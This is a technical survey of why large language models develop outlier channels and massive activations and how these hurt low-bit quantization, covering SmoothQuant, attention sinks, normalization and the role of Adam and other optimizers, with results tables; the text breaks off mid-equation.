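SmoothQuant (Xiao et al., 2022) reports that outlier channels were about 100 times as large as most activations in the models it studied. When all channels shared one scale for 8-bit quantization, the remaining channels had only two or three usable levels. Giving each token its own scale did not help, because the same channels were large at every token. On OPT-66B, average accuracy over four tasks was 69.5% in 16 bits, 33.1% with a single scale and 32.9% with a scale per token. In a simulation with a scale per channel, it was 69.4%.

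The per-channel scales used in the simulation are hard to use on real hardware because every term in a matrix multiplication must be rescaled separately. Graphics processors get their speed from long, uninterrupted runs of integer multiplications and additions, and Xiao and colleagues explain that inserting slower conversions into these runs slows them down.

SmoothQuant gets part of the benefit by changing the numbers before any rounding takes place. It divides each activation channel by a factor $s_m$ and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor, which leaves every output unchanged:

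$$\sum_m W_{nm}x_m = \sum_m (W_{nm}s_m)\,\frac{x_m}{s_m}, \qquad s_m = \frac{(\max|x_m|)^{\alpha}}{(\max_n|W_{nm}|)^{1-\alpha}}.$$

Engineers measure the maximum of $|x_m|$ on sample texts, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the range moves into the weights. Suppose that an outlier channel peaks at 64, an ordinary channel peaks at 1, and the weights for both peak at 0.25. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the factors are 16 and 2. Both the activations and the weights then peak at 4 in the outlier channel and 0.5 in the ordinary one, so the 64-fold gap in the activations has become an 8-fold gap in both. The division usually adds no work at inference, because engineers can fold it into the parameters of the preceding normalization layer.

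On OPT-175B, average accuracy over seven tasks was 66.9% in 16 bits, 35.5% with plain INT8 rounding and 66.8% with SmoothQuant's fastest setting. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 10.99, 93,080 and 11.17 respectively. When $\alpha$, which sets the balance between activations and weights, was outside a range of about 0.4 to 0.6, one or the other became too hard to round.

Both remedies depend on the outliers lying in individual channels, and this alignment with the coordinate axes also creates the rounding problem. Scaling channels one at a time can shrink a peak in a single channel, but it cannot isolate a direction spread over thousands of them.

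### Why 4 bits remained difficult

In the example above, INT8 has 127 levels on each side of zero, so an ordinary channel that peaks at one eighth of the largest value can still use about 16 of them. INT4 has only seven, so the same channel peaks at 0.875 of a step, which rounds to 1. Anything below about 57% of that peak rounds to zero. Moving the rest of the gap into the weights does not help in W4A4, because the weights also have only seven levels.

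*DFRot* (Xiang and Zhang, 2024) reports perplexities for Llama models with 4-bit weights and a separate activation scale for each token. Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 7.29 with 8-bit activations and over 100 with 4-bit activations. Llama 2 13B went from 6.01 to over 100. The method failed on two 7-billion-parameter models at both activation widths. Rotating the model before rounding it, which a later section describes, recovers most of the performance lost with 4-bit activations.

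### Massive activations

Outlier channels are large at most tokens, but a second kind of extreme value appears at only a few tokens, often just the first one in the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues named these values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). According to *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 paper's criterion requires an activation to exceed 100 and also exceed 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same token's vector.

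The same channel can show both patterns. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-235B-A22B, the first token's activations exceeded 1,000 in channels 1806 and 1423. Channel 1423 was also unusually large at most other tokens, though far less so than at the first.

Massive activations and outlier channels harm quantization differently. If a whole tensor shares one scale, a massive activation at one token makes the quantization grid coarser for every token. If each token has its own scale, the massive activation affects only its own token, while an outlier channel still affects all of them.

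With per-token scales, tokens with massive activations can look easy to round because the massive values dominate the signal. Xiang and Zhang measured a smaller 4-bit error on these tokens than on ordinary ones.

Even after one type of random rotation, Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 10.15 with 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4). Keeping only the tokens with massive activations, often fewer than one in a thousand, in 16 bits lowered it to 7.68. Errors on these few tokens affect the rest of the text because later tokens attend to them.

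### Measurements on recent models

Large activations remain common. Chen and colleagues ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 open checkpoints from eight model families, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Twenty of the 24 met the criterion for massive activations, and 22 had their largest activation in the residual stream.

The peak activation was 132 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 35,328 in Qwen3-32B and 696,320 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Within a family, larger models usually had larger peaks, but family mattered more than size. Peaks grew from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, but shrank from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLPs, had peaks 14 and 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size in the two available comparisons. Across four checkpoints of Ling-mini, the peak rose modestly with longer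 training, from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

Chen and colleagues also rounded the residual stream of eight models to INT8 with one scale per tensor. Signal exceeded noise by 29 dB in Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has low peaks, but by only 10–14 dB in most models with higher peaks. Clipping the top 0.1% of values reduced the ratio to below 0.5 dB in most models, which means the error was nearly as large as the signal, presumably because the clipped values held most of the energy. Deployed systems usually round the normalized inputs to weight matrices instead of the residual stream, so the test is more useful for comparing models than for predicting their accuracy. Peak size didn't fully explain the differences between models, since two other Qwen3.5 models also had low peaks but did much worse than the 0.8B model.

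These maxima do not show whether the same channels are large at most tokens. Qiu and colleagues answered that for four model families by averaging each channel over tokens and layers.

| Model | Massive activations | Outlier channels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Yes, above 1,000 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | None prominent; maximum 38.5 | Yes |
| GPT-OSS | None | Yes |

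Outlier channels were thus the more persistent of the two patterns. The result for GPT-OSS conflicts with the survey by Chen and colleagues, who recorded a value of 43,008 in the residual stream of the model's 20-billion-parameter version. A difference in model version or tokens examined might explain the conflict, but the cause can't be determined from either paper.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum activation of only 30–40 for Llama 3 8B, compared with about 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, yet Xiang and Zhang found tokens with massive activations in Llama 3 8B. A study that leaves out the first token can miss these activations entirely, so a low maximum is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens were measured.

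### Attention heads that need to contribute nothing

One explanation for massive activations starts with the arithmetic of attention. An attention head gives every earlier token a score $z_j$ and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

An attention head outputs a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. The weights always add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant and the best output would be zero. Chen and colleagues recount that *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) connected outliers to heads in this situation.

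Such a head can still produce almost nothing if it puts nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Researchers call this token, often the first in the text, an attention sink. The sink needs a much higher score than the other tokens. If 1,000 other tokens each have a score of 0, the sink needs a score of about 11.5 to receive 99% of the weight.

Massive activations help produce that score. When one or two channels of the first token hold enormous values, normalization leaves a vector that is close to zero in every other channel. The next matrix receives almost the same input whatever the text is, and turns it into a nearly constant key, the vector that other tokens' queries are compared with to compute their scores. Heads throughout the model can learn to give this key a high score.

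If this account is correct, a head with another way to contribute nothing should not need massive activations. The two models in the table above that lack massive activations both have such an alternative. GPT-OSS adds a learned term to the softmax denominator, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than 1. Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by a learned factor that depends on the input and can be close to zero. Qiu, Wang and colleagues studied this design in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025).

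Qiu and colleagues tested the gate in a controlled comparison of 2-billion-parameter models, each trained on 120 billion tokens. The gate reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 2,800 and the loss from 1.964 to 1.957. The outlier channels remained, so the need for attention heads to contribute nothing does not explain them.

### Rescaling through normalization

Qiu and colleagues propose that outlier channels, which they call residual sinks, serve a similar purpose in the normalization layers. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, so the network can shrink all the other channels by making one channel large. Suppose the ordinary channels together have length 3 and the outlier has magnitude 4. The whole vector then has length 5, and after normalization the ordinary channels have 3/5 of the length they would have without the outlier.

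The outlier has then done its work, and the normalizer's learned multipliers nearly remove it. In one model, most multipliers were close to 1, but the multiplier for the outlier channel was as low as 0.004. If the outlier holds a fraction $r$ of the vector's length, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest multiplier and the outlier's own multiplier is at most $\epsilon\lambda_{\max}$, the root mean square of the result is at most

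$$\lambda_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2r^2}.$$

When $\epsilon$ is small, this bound falls as the outlier grows.

To test the idea, Qiu and colleagues removed or restricted outliers in their 2-billion-parameter model and then offered it other ways to rescale.

| Change | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Normalization replaced by a function of each value alone | 73 | 2.216 |
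| Activations clipped at 100 | – | Training diverged |
| Activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and learned multipliers before normalization | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and a gate after normalization | 430 | 1.951 |

The first four rows support the claim that outliers are useful, although the model without normalization trained only at a much lower learning rate, which may account for some of its higher loss. The last four rows qualify the claim in the paper's subtitle that outlier-driven rescaling is essential. With gated attention, capping every activation in the stream at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. A gate after normalization gave the lowest loss in the table, with far smaller peaks than in the original model. Some way to rescale activations seems to be necessary, and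 outliers are one way to do it. Qiu and colleagues leave open why rescaling helps training.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) also supports the view that large activations have a function. In its experiments, models with 160 and 290 million parameters produced their answers from a separate, protected part of the residual stream. The models recreated massive activations there, again at the first token and in fixed coordinates, although these should have disappeared if they were a by-product of one stream having too many jobs. The models had no gate or other substitute, so the result is compatible with the finding that a suitable alternative reduces massive activations.

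Neither function fully explains why the peaks lie on single coordinates. RMSNorm divides by a quantity that depends only on the vector's length, so a large component in any direction would shrink the rest equally well. The learned multipliers act on single channels, so they can easily remove an outlier on one coordinate afterwards. But the next matrix could cancel a component in any direction, and He, Noci and colleagues (2024) found that outliers persist without the multipliers, as Qiu and colleagues note. Researchers have therefore also looked for a cause in the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights.

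### The benefit and the rounding cost

Outliers can help a model in 16 bits and hurt it in 4, so it matters in practice whether a model can keep the benefit without the extreme activations. Qiu and colleagues trained three versions of a mixture-of-experts model with about 25 billion parameters, all with gated attention. They applied SmoothQuant and then rounded the weights and activations to FP4. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

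| Version | 16-bit score | FP4 score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention only | 52.7 | 51.2 | 1.5 |
| With learned multipliers before normalization | 53.0 | 50.2 | 2.8 |
| With a gate after normalization | 54.8 | 53.6 | 1.2 |

The gate improved the model in both formats. The learned multipliers roughly halved the largest activation in the residual stream, from 1,960 to 988, yet this version lost the most from rounding, probably because the multipliers recreate large values inside the normalization step, so the matrices may still receive uneven inputs. All the losses are modest compared with the collapse of Llama models in INT4. The test used Nvidia's FP4 format, which has small blocks and unevenly spaced levels, so it provides little evidence about INT4 with one scale per token.

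Smaller peaks don't necessarily mean less damage in image models either. In *Colinearity Decay*, Tong, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of reducing outliers while training vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. TWEO penalizes large activations directly, while Colinearity Decay shrinks weights that amplify the strongest outputs of the preceding matrix. The results for ViT-B with one W4A4 method were as follows.

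| Training | Largest block output | Full-precision accuracy | W4A4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 251 | 81.4% | 76.5% |
| TWEO | 19 | 81.2% | 73.9% |
| Colinearity Decay | 162 | 81.6% | 77.8% |

On one architecture, TWEO removed most of the activation peak but made the quantized model worse, although full-precision accuracy barely changed. On another, Swin-T, it cut the peak from 498 to 48 and raised W4A4 accuracy from 71.3% to 76.3%. Reducing peaks can therefore help considerably, but the accuracy lost to quantization also depends on factors other than the size of the largest activation.

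Nearly all the language models in these measurements had their activations rounded to low precision only after training. DeepSeek-V3 is an exception, because its developers used 8-bit floating-point arithmetic in training. Outliers caused OPT-175B's perplexity to reach 93,080 after plain rounding, but this degradation had no influence on the weights, which were already trained. Models rounded only after training cannot show whether a network would shrink its outliers, move them to other coordinates or find another way to rescale if rounding error were part of its training loss.

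Experiments that restrict activations during training only approximate the effect of rounding. Clipping changes the outlier, while rounding with a shared scale stores the outlier accurately but makes the other values that share the scale less precise. Pressure toward sparse activity can make an outlier grow, which is the opposite of what a penalty on peaks does. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* found this when it applied such pressure to the protected part of the stream.

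## Experiments on whether precision or the optimizer makes coordinates special

Ordinary training in 16-bit floating point already rounds numbers slightly. If this rounding made it useful to keep features on separate coordinates, it could explain why outliers line up with the axes in models that never used 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein suggested such an explanation, and Elhage and colleagues tested it on their 200-million-parameter transformer.

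### The floating-point hypothesis

A floating-point format keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so adding a small number to a much larger one can erase the small one. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 0.9 rounds to 256. According to the hypothesis, a network that combines features of very different sizes loses less information if it puts them in different coordinates.

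The vector (256, 0.9), for example, holds a strong and a weak feature on separate coordinates, and bfloat16 stores both almost exactly. A 45-degree rotation turns it into (180.38, 181.66), which bfloat16 rounds to (180, 182). Rotating back gives 1.41 for the weak feature instead of 0.9.

INT8 with a shared scale gives the opposite result. On the original axes its step is 256/127, or about 2, so 0.9 rounds to zero. After the rotation the step is only 1.43, and rotating back recovers the 0.9 as 1.01. The floating-point hypothesis predicts a push toward the axes, while a shared integer scale usually pushes strong features away from them, so evidence against the first effect is not evidence against the second.

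### Kurtosis as a test for special axes

Elhage and colleagues first checked that their model had outliers. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through it and looked for residual stream channels in which any activation exceeded 6 in absolute value. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such channels out of 1,280, and the outliers grew with depth.

The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also devised a test that needs no threshold. If features have no reason to line up with the coordinates, each should point in a random direction. Drawing every coordinate from the same Gaussian distribution and rescaling the vector gives a random direction, so the coordinates of a random direction look like Gaussian samples. The same is true of a sum of random directions. The coordinates of one token's activation vector should then have a kurtosis of about 3, and averaging the kurtosis over many tokens removes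 most of the sampling error.

The kurtosis of the trained model's activations was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the same activations, the kurtosis fell almost exactly to 3, so the heavy tails were specific to the original coordinate axes.

This test can miss a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that features with Gaussian strengths would give a kurtosis of 3 even if they lay on the axes. If activations were spread unusually evenly across the axes, the kurtosis would be below 3. For example, a vector with equal numbers of 7s and −7s has a kurtosis of 1.

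Later papers use the same word for other quantities. Some report excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3, so that a Gaussian scores 0. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, instead calculate the root mean square $s_j$ of each channel over many tokens and then compare the channels:

$$\text{Kurt} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}.$$

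This version is 1 when all channels are equally large and approaches $d$ when one channel dominates. Suppose 1,000 tokens each have a single nonzero activation of the same size, each in a different one of 1,000 channels. The kurtosis within each token is close to 1,000, but the version by He and colleagues is 1 because every channel has the same root mean square. It therefore detects persistent outlier channels but not peaks that move from token to token. To capture peaks within tokens, He and colleagues also report the max-median ratio, which is the largest absolute value in a token's vector divided by the median absolute value.

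### Rotations during training

Rotating the model after training had barely changed its loss, so floating-point rounding probably doesn't have a strong effect in the forward pass. Rounding could still matter during training, since gradients also span many orders of magnitude. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks.

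In the first model, every block used the same rotation $Q$, adding $Q^\top F(Qx)$ to the stream instead of $F(x)$. The stream therefore had one set of axes and all the blocks shared another. In the second model, every read from the stream and every write to it had its own random rotation. The weight matrices could absorb any of these rotations, so both models could express the same functions as the ordinary model. They also reached essentially the same loss, but their kurtosis differed.

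| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis in the MLP's input |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Far above 3 | Far above 3 |
| One shared rotation | About 3 | Similar to the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly raised, mostly in early layers |

The computer adds up the residual stream in the stream's own coordinates. If lost precision in those sums caused the alignment, the model with one shared rotation should have developed outliers in those coordinates. It developed them instead in the coordinates in which the blocks compute. The unchanged loss is further evidence against the hypothesis, because if the standard axes protected precision, forcing a network to work in several unrelated bases should have raised the loss. The result with independent rotations suggests that a single layer produces only a small effect and that large outliers require many layers to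 share the same axes.

LayerNorm was another possible cause, because its mean subtraction and per-channel multipliers depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with neither feature. It performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

That left Adam, the standard optimizer for transformers, as the strongest axis-dependent operation Elhage and colleagues knew of. Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the coordinates in which the computer stores the weights. They argued by elimination and did not train a model with a different optimizer, and they allow that an unidentified mechanism might also be involved.

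They call their evidence against precision as the cause of special coordinates strong but not completely airtight. It applies to ordinary floating-point arithmetic, in which each number's rounding error depends on that number's own size. They did not test INT8 or INT4 with a shared scale, where the choice of axes strongly affects a trained model.

### How Adam distinguishes the axes

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, moves the weights $\theta$ against the gradient $g$ of the loss by an amount set by the learning rate $\eta$. Adam also keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, gives the update as follows, here without weight decay and a correction for the first few steps:

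$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2,$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

Adam does not treat all directions alike, because it applies the square, the root and the division to each weight separately. Suppose two weights have the gradient (5, 0). With bias correction and a negligible $\epsilon$, Adam's first step divides each nonzero gradient by its absolute value, so it moves the first weight by $\eta$ and leaves the second unchanged. If the weights are rotated so that the gradient becomes (4, 3), Adam moves both by $\eta$, whereas rotating its original step would give $0.8\eta$ and $0.6\eta$. SGD does treat all directions alike, so it moves the rotated weights by $4\eta$ and $3\eta$, which is its original step rotated.

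*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measured how rotating the coordinates affects different optimizers in a matrix-fitting problem. A rotation that mixed all the coordinates changed Adam's fitted matrix by about a third of its size. Gradient descent and a variant of Adam with a single scale for all weights produced the same matrix with or without the rotation, to within floating-point error. Reordering coordinates and flipping signs did not change Adam's fitted matrix either, because each weight then keeps its own running averages.

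Mixing the coordinates did not make Adam's results systematically better or worse across twelve problem instances. The initial weights came from a distribution with no preferred direction, so no basis could be best on average. An optimizer can therefore depend strongly on the axes even when they offer no advantage. This is consistent with Elhage and colleagues' finding that transformers train equally well without special axes in the residual stream.

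The earlier experiments did not compare optimizers directly, but an experiment on a transformer with 12 million parameters did. When the model was trained with Adam on simple children's stories, its residual stream had an excess kurtosis above 100. When it was trained with SGD and momentum, the excess kurtosis stayed near 0. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which makes the comparison impractical for large models. Because both runs used the same architecture and data, the result is strong evidence that the optimizer causes the alignment at this scale.

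It is still unclear exactly how Adam's dependence on the axes produces a few very large channels. He et al. split the change in kurtosis at each training step into terms with different powers of the learning rate. Most of the growth came from the higher-order terms, which matter more when steps are large.

### Interaction with normalization

He et al. trained transformers with about 130 million parameters, mostly on code, and first varied the normalization. Every standard type of normalization they placed before the blocks led to outliers, and kurtosis peaked at more than 10,000 times its initial value. The version without learned multipliers had the highest kurtosis, so those multipliers cannot be the root cause of the outliers.

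Removing normalization altogether had a much larger effect. To keep the network trainable, He and colleagues scaled down each block's contribution to the residual stream. They also normalized the queries and keys inside attention to stop heads from putting all their weight on one token. At 1.2 billion parameters, this design, called the Outlier Protected block, matched the ordinary design's perplexity of 13.9, and its kurtosis was up to four orders of magnitude lower. At 7 billion parameters, average kurtosis exceeded 600 in the ordinary model and peaked below 10 in the protected one, and their losses matched after 6 billion training tokens.

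To explain why normalization matters, He and colleagues connect kurtosis to the similarity between tokens. Let $x_\alpha$ be the activation vector of token $\alpha$, let there be $n$ tokens, and rescale the activations so that their average square is 1. Then

$$d\cdot\text{Kurt} + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\sum_\alpha x_{\alpha i}x_{\alpha j}\Big)^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\alpha,\beta}(x_\alpha\cdot x_\beta)^2.$$

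The right-hand side is the average squared dot product between tokens. When all tokens have similar vectors, this average is large, so either the kurtosis or the second term on the left, which measures correlations between channels, must also be large. In the ordinary 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the highest kurtosis (over 1,000) also had the most similar tokens, and their average correlation peaked above 0.8.

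The identity does not determine which of the two terms grows. If every token has the vector (1, 1, 1, 1), the kurtosis is 1 and the correlations account for the rest, while if every token has (2, 0, 0, 0), the kurtosis is 4 and the correlations are zero. A rotation turns one case into the other and leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Similar tokens therefore produce a large common component, but something else must concentrate it on a few channels. This fits the earlier observation that much of an outlier channel's value is a constant offset.

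Adam is the obvious candidate for an optimizer that makes coordinates special, because it scales each one individually. He et al. found that the link between token similarity and kurtosis depends on whether the optimizer does this. They suggest that extreme outliers come from the interaction between this scaling and normalization before each block.

### Changing the optimizer

Several optimizer changes reduced kurtosis even with normalization in place. Lowering the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 did so without slowing training in the smaller models. Raising Adam's $\epsilon$ also reduced kurtosis. When $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{v_t}$, it dominates the denominator, so Adam scales the updates to all weights by nearly the same factor and behaves more like SGD.

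The optimizer SOAP is a more specific test of the role of the axes. It still scales coordinates individually, but first rotates each weight matrix into axes calculated from past gradients, then rotates the update back. These axes come from Shampoo, an older optimizer that rescales a gradient matrix using statistics of its rows and columns. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) proves that if the first layer's weights are rotated on their input side, Shampoo's updates to that layer rotate to match, and its updates to later layers stay the same.

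SOAP produced much smaller outliers than Adam. AdaFactor, which also scales weights individually, showed the same improvement when He and colleagues ran it in Shampoo's axes. So individual scaling produces much smaller outliers when it doesn't use the coordinates in which the model stores its weights.

He and colleagues then measured the consequences for INT8 quantization in OPT-125m, a small language model they trained on about 12 billion tokens. The table gives their version of kurtosis, averaged over layers, and perplexity before and after quantization. In every row except the default ones, they also omitted dropout (the random removal of activations during training) and used a higher learning rate.

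| Design | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Unquantized | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam, default settings | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| Ordinary | Adam | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Ordinary | Adam, larger $\epsilon$ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| Ordinary | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention | Adam | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 |
| Gated attention | SOAP | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.64 |
| Outlier Protected | Adam, default settings | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.01 |
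| Outlier Protected | Adam | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

SOAP made the ordinary design usable in INT8 and also improved its unquantized perplexity. The best combination lost only 0.16 points of perplexity to rounding. None of these models had a rounding penalty in its training loss, so the improvement came entirely from the architecture and the optimizer.

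Kurtosis is only a rough guide to the INT8 loss in this table. With the larger $\epsilon$, the ordinary design had lower kurtosis than in the row above but a much higher INT8 perplexity. The perplexities in these failed cases vary widely with the sample texts used to set the quantizer's range (the standard deviation for the first row is 50), so their order means little. The gated model with Adam is better evidence, because its kurtosis is higher than that of the ordinary model with default settings, yet INT8 raised its perplexity by only about 2 points.

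### Number formats and regularization

Adam does not always produce models that are hard to quantize. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, used AdamW, the common variant of Adam with weight decay, throughout. They repeatedly trained the same 6-billion-parameter architecture from scratch with different settings and measured how much performance each version lost when they rounded its weights and activations to INT8.

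Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, made the models more robust to quantization. Performance fell by 1.36% with a weight decay of 0.001 and by 0.09% with 0.1. Gradient clipping, which limits the overall length of the gradient, also helped.

Dropout made quantization more harmful. This conflicts with He and colleagues' finding that removing dropout raised the kurtosis of the ordinary OPT-125m model from 25.6 to 46.7. The two groups used different model sizes and measured different things, so dropout may not have a consistent effect.

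The comparison of training formats bears directly on the floating-point hypothesis. fp16 keeps 11 significant binary digits, three more than bfloat16, but covers a much narrower range of magnitudes. If imprecise sums encouraged outliers, models trained in bfloat16 should be less robust to quantization, but Ahmadian and colleagues found that models trained in fp16 were less robust. In an example layer, the INT8 rounding error in the attention input was 6.9 times as large for the model trained in fp16 as for the one trained in bfloat16.

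They connect this result to numerical stability, because very small numbers become zero sooner in fp16. The number format used in training can therefore affect later quantization, though probably through its range rather than its number of digits. The experiment did not test whether features align with the axes, so it does not contradict Elhage and colleagues' conclusion about what causes that alignment.

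Ahmadian and colleagues combined the best settings in a 52-billion-parameter model, and INT8 rounding changed its average performance by less than 0.3%. OPT-66B, the OPT model closest in size, lost about 42% on three of the same tasks, so size alone does not make a model fragile. Ahmadian and colleagues also tried to predict fragility by counting outlier channels with the criterion from *LLM.int8()*, but its threshold of 6 was too high for their models, and adjusted versions did not clearly track the loss from quantization.

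### Removing outliers at a larger scale

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined several of these ideas in models with 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced Adam with Muon for most weight matrices. Muon factors the gradient matrix, smoothed over recent steps, as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain orthogonal directions and $\Sigma$ contains their strengths. It then drops $\Sigma$ and updates the weights with $UV^\top$. Rotating $G$ to $QG$ rotates the update to $QUV^\top$, so Muon has no preferred axes.

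Two other parts of the model still treated channels individually. Park and colleagues gave each normalization layer a single learned multiplier instead of one per channel. They kept Adam for the embedding tables because Muon would have slowed training there. They then added a learned matrix after the input embedding and another before the output to spread out any outliers that Adam created.

The table compares models trained on 100 billion tokens. The last two columns give perplexity with 4-bit weights and activations, first with plain rounding and then with a Hadamard transform inside the MLP.

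| Training | Excess kurtosis | 16-bit | W4A4 | W4A4 with Hadamard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 | about 100,000 | about 30,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 | 934 | 15.7 |
| Muon for embeddings too | 361 | 11.7 | about 1,000,000 | 24.5 |
| All changes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.4 | 13.4 |

Changing the main optimizer to Muon barely reduced kurtosis. Combining Muon with the changes to the normalization and embeddings removed the outliers almost completely without worsening 16-bit perplexity. The full method also kept the model free of outliers in a run on a trillion tokens, with about 2% more training time than Adam.

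These results make it less clear that Adam alone is responsible for outliers. An optimizer without preferred axes prevented them in the 12-million-parameter model but not here, where Adam still trained the embeddings and the normalization layers had separate multipliers for each channel. Even with Muon training the embeddings, excess kurtosis was still 361. A larger model may have several sources of axis preference, any of which can produce outliers.

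Kurtosis again predicted 4-bit performance poorly. The first two models in the table had similar kurtosis, but their W4A4 perplexities differed by a factor of about 100. The model with a kurtosis of 361 did worst of all with plain rounding.

The outlier-free model still had attention sinks, so sinks evidently don't require massive activations. Park and colleagues report that their model creates sinks through large positive scores on particular tokens.

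### Models without a residual path

The residual path may help outliers persist. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) stopped adding each block's input to its output, so every block replaces the vector instead of updating it.

They argue that when a dense weight matrix computes each new coordinate from many old ones, and none of them dominates, averaging makes the result close to Gaussian. For independent inputs with excess kurtosis $\gamma$ and an orthogonal matrix whose entries are all of similar size, the excess kurtosis after mixing is of order $\gamma/d$. A residual connection adds the old coordinate $x_j$ to the new one without mixing it, so a heavy tail on that coordinate can survive from layer to layer.

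The mixing argument requires weight matrices to stay close to orthogonal during training. Ji and colleagues analyze simplified optimizers and show that updates based on the sign of each gradient can destroy this orthogonality much faster than updates like Muon's. Sign-based updates resemble Adam's. Their theory predicts near-Gaussian activations only when a model has no residual path, starts with orthogonal weights and uses an optimizer that acts on whole matrices.

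They tested this prediction in 24-layer models trained on about 13 billion tokens, using KL Shampoo, a recent variant of Shampoo. With Adam, the ordinary model's excess kurtosis grew throughout training, and KL Shampoo slowed this growth but didn't stop it. The residual-free model's excess kurtosis stayed near zero. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, with one activation scale per tensor.

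| Model | 16-bit | W8A12 | W8A8 | W8A6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Adam | 44.9% | 37.8% | 36.9% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary, KL Shampoo | 45.2% | 45.3% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| Residual-free, KL Shampoo | 43.5% | 43.3% | 42.9% | 41.4% |

Random guessing would score about 35%, so both ordinary models had lost most of their ability by W8A6. The residual-free model kept most of its ability, but in 16 bits it scored up to 1.7 points lower than the ordinary models. It also trained about a third as fast as the ordinary model with Adam. Outliers therefore have some connection to residual paths, which make deep networks easier to train, although a model with the Outlier Protected block can keep its residual path and still have low kurtosis.

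### Outlier measures across optimizers

If outliers were the main cause of quantization loss, optimizers that produce smaller outliers should give models that are more robust to quantization. Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Outliers*, using six optimizers and models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. At each size, they compared models with the same validation loss, so that differences after quantization would not simply reflect better training. They then rounded weights and activations to INT4, with a separate activation scale for each token.

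Muon gave the lowest max-median ratios and Shampoo the highest, yet Muon's larger models lost far more accuracy.

| Optimizer | W4A4 accuracy, 760 million parameters | W4A4 accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 59.2% | 62.5% |
| Muon | 50.0% | 47.8% |
| PSGD | 52.1% | – |
| Scion | 53.7% | – |
| Shampoo | 59.3% | 63.9% |
| SOAP | 46.2% | – |

Across the 760-million-parameter models, neither the max-median ratio nor kurtosis correlated much with accuracy after quantization. Vlassis and colleagues measured both at the output of the last transformer block, so these metrics do not describe outliers throughout the network. The ranking of optimizers depends somewhat on the measure used. Shampoo's 500-million-parameter model had the best accuracy after quantization but the worst test loss.

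To find out what does predict the damage, Vlassis and colleagues tracked the error through the network. Let $R_\ell$ be the squared length of the error after module $\ell$, divided by the squared length of the correct activations. They split it exactly into three parts:

$$R_\ell = A_\ell + B_\ell + C_\ell.$$

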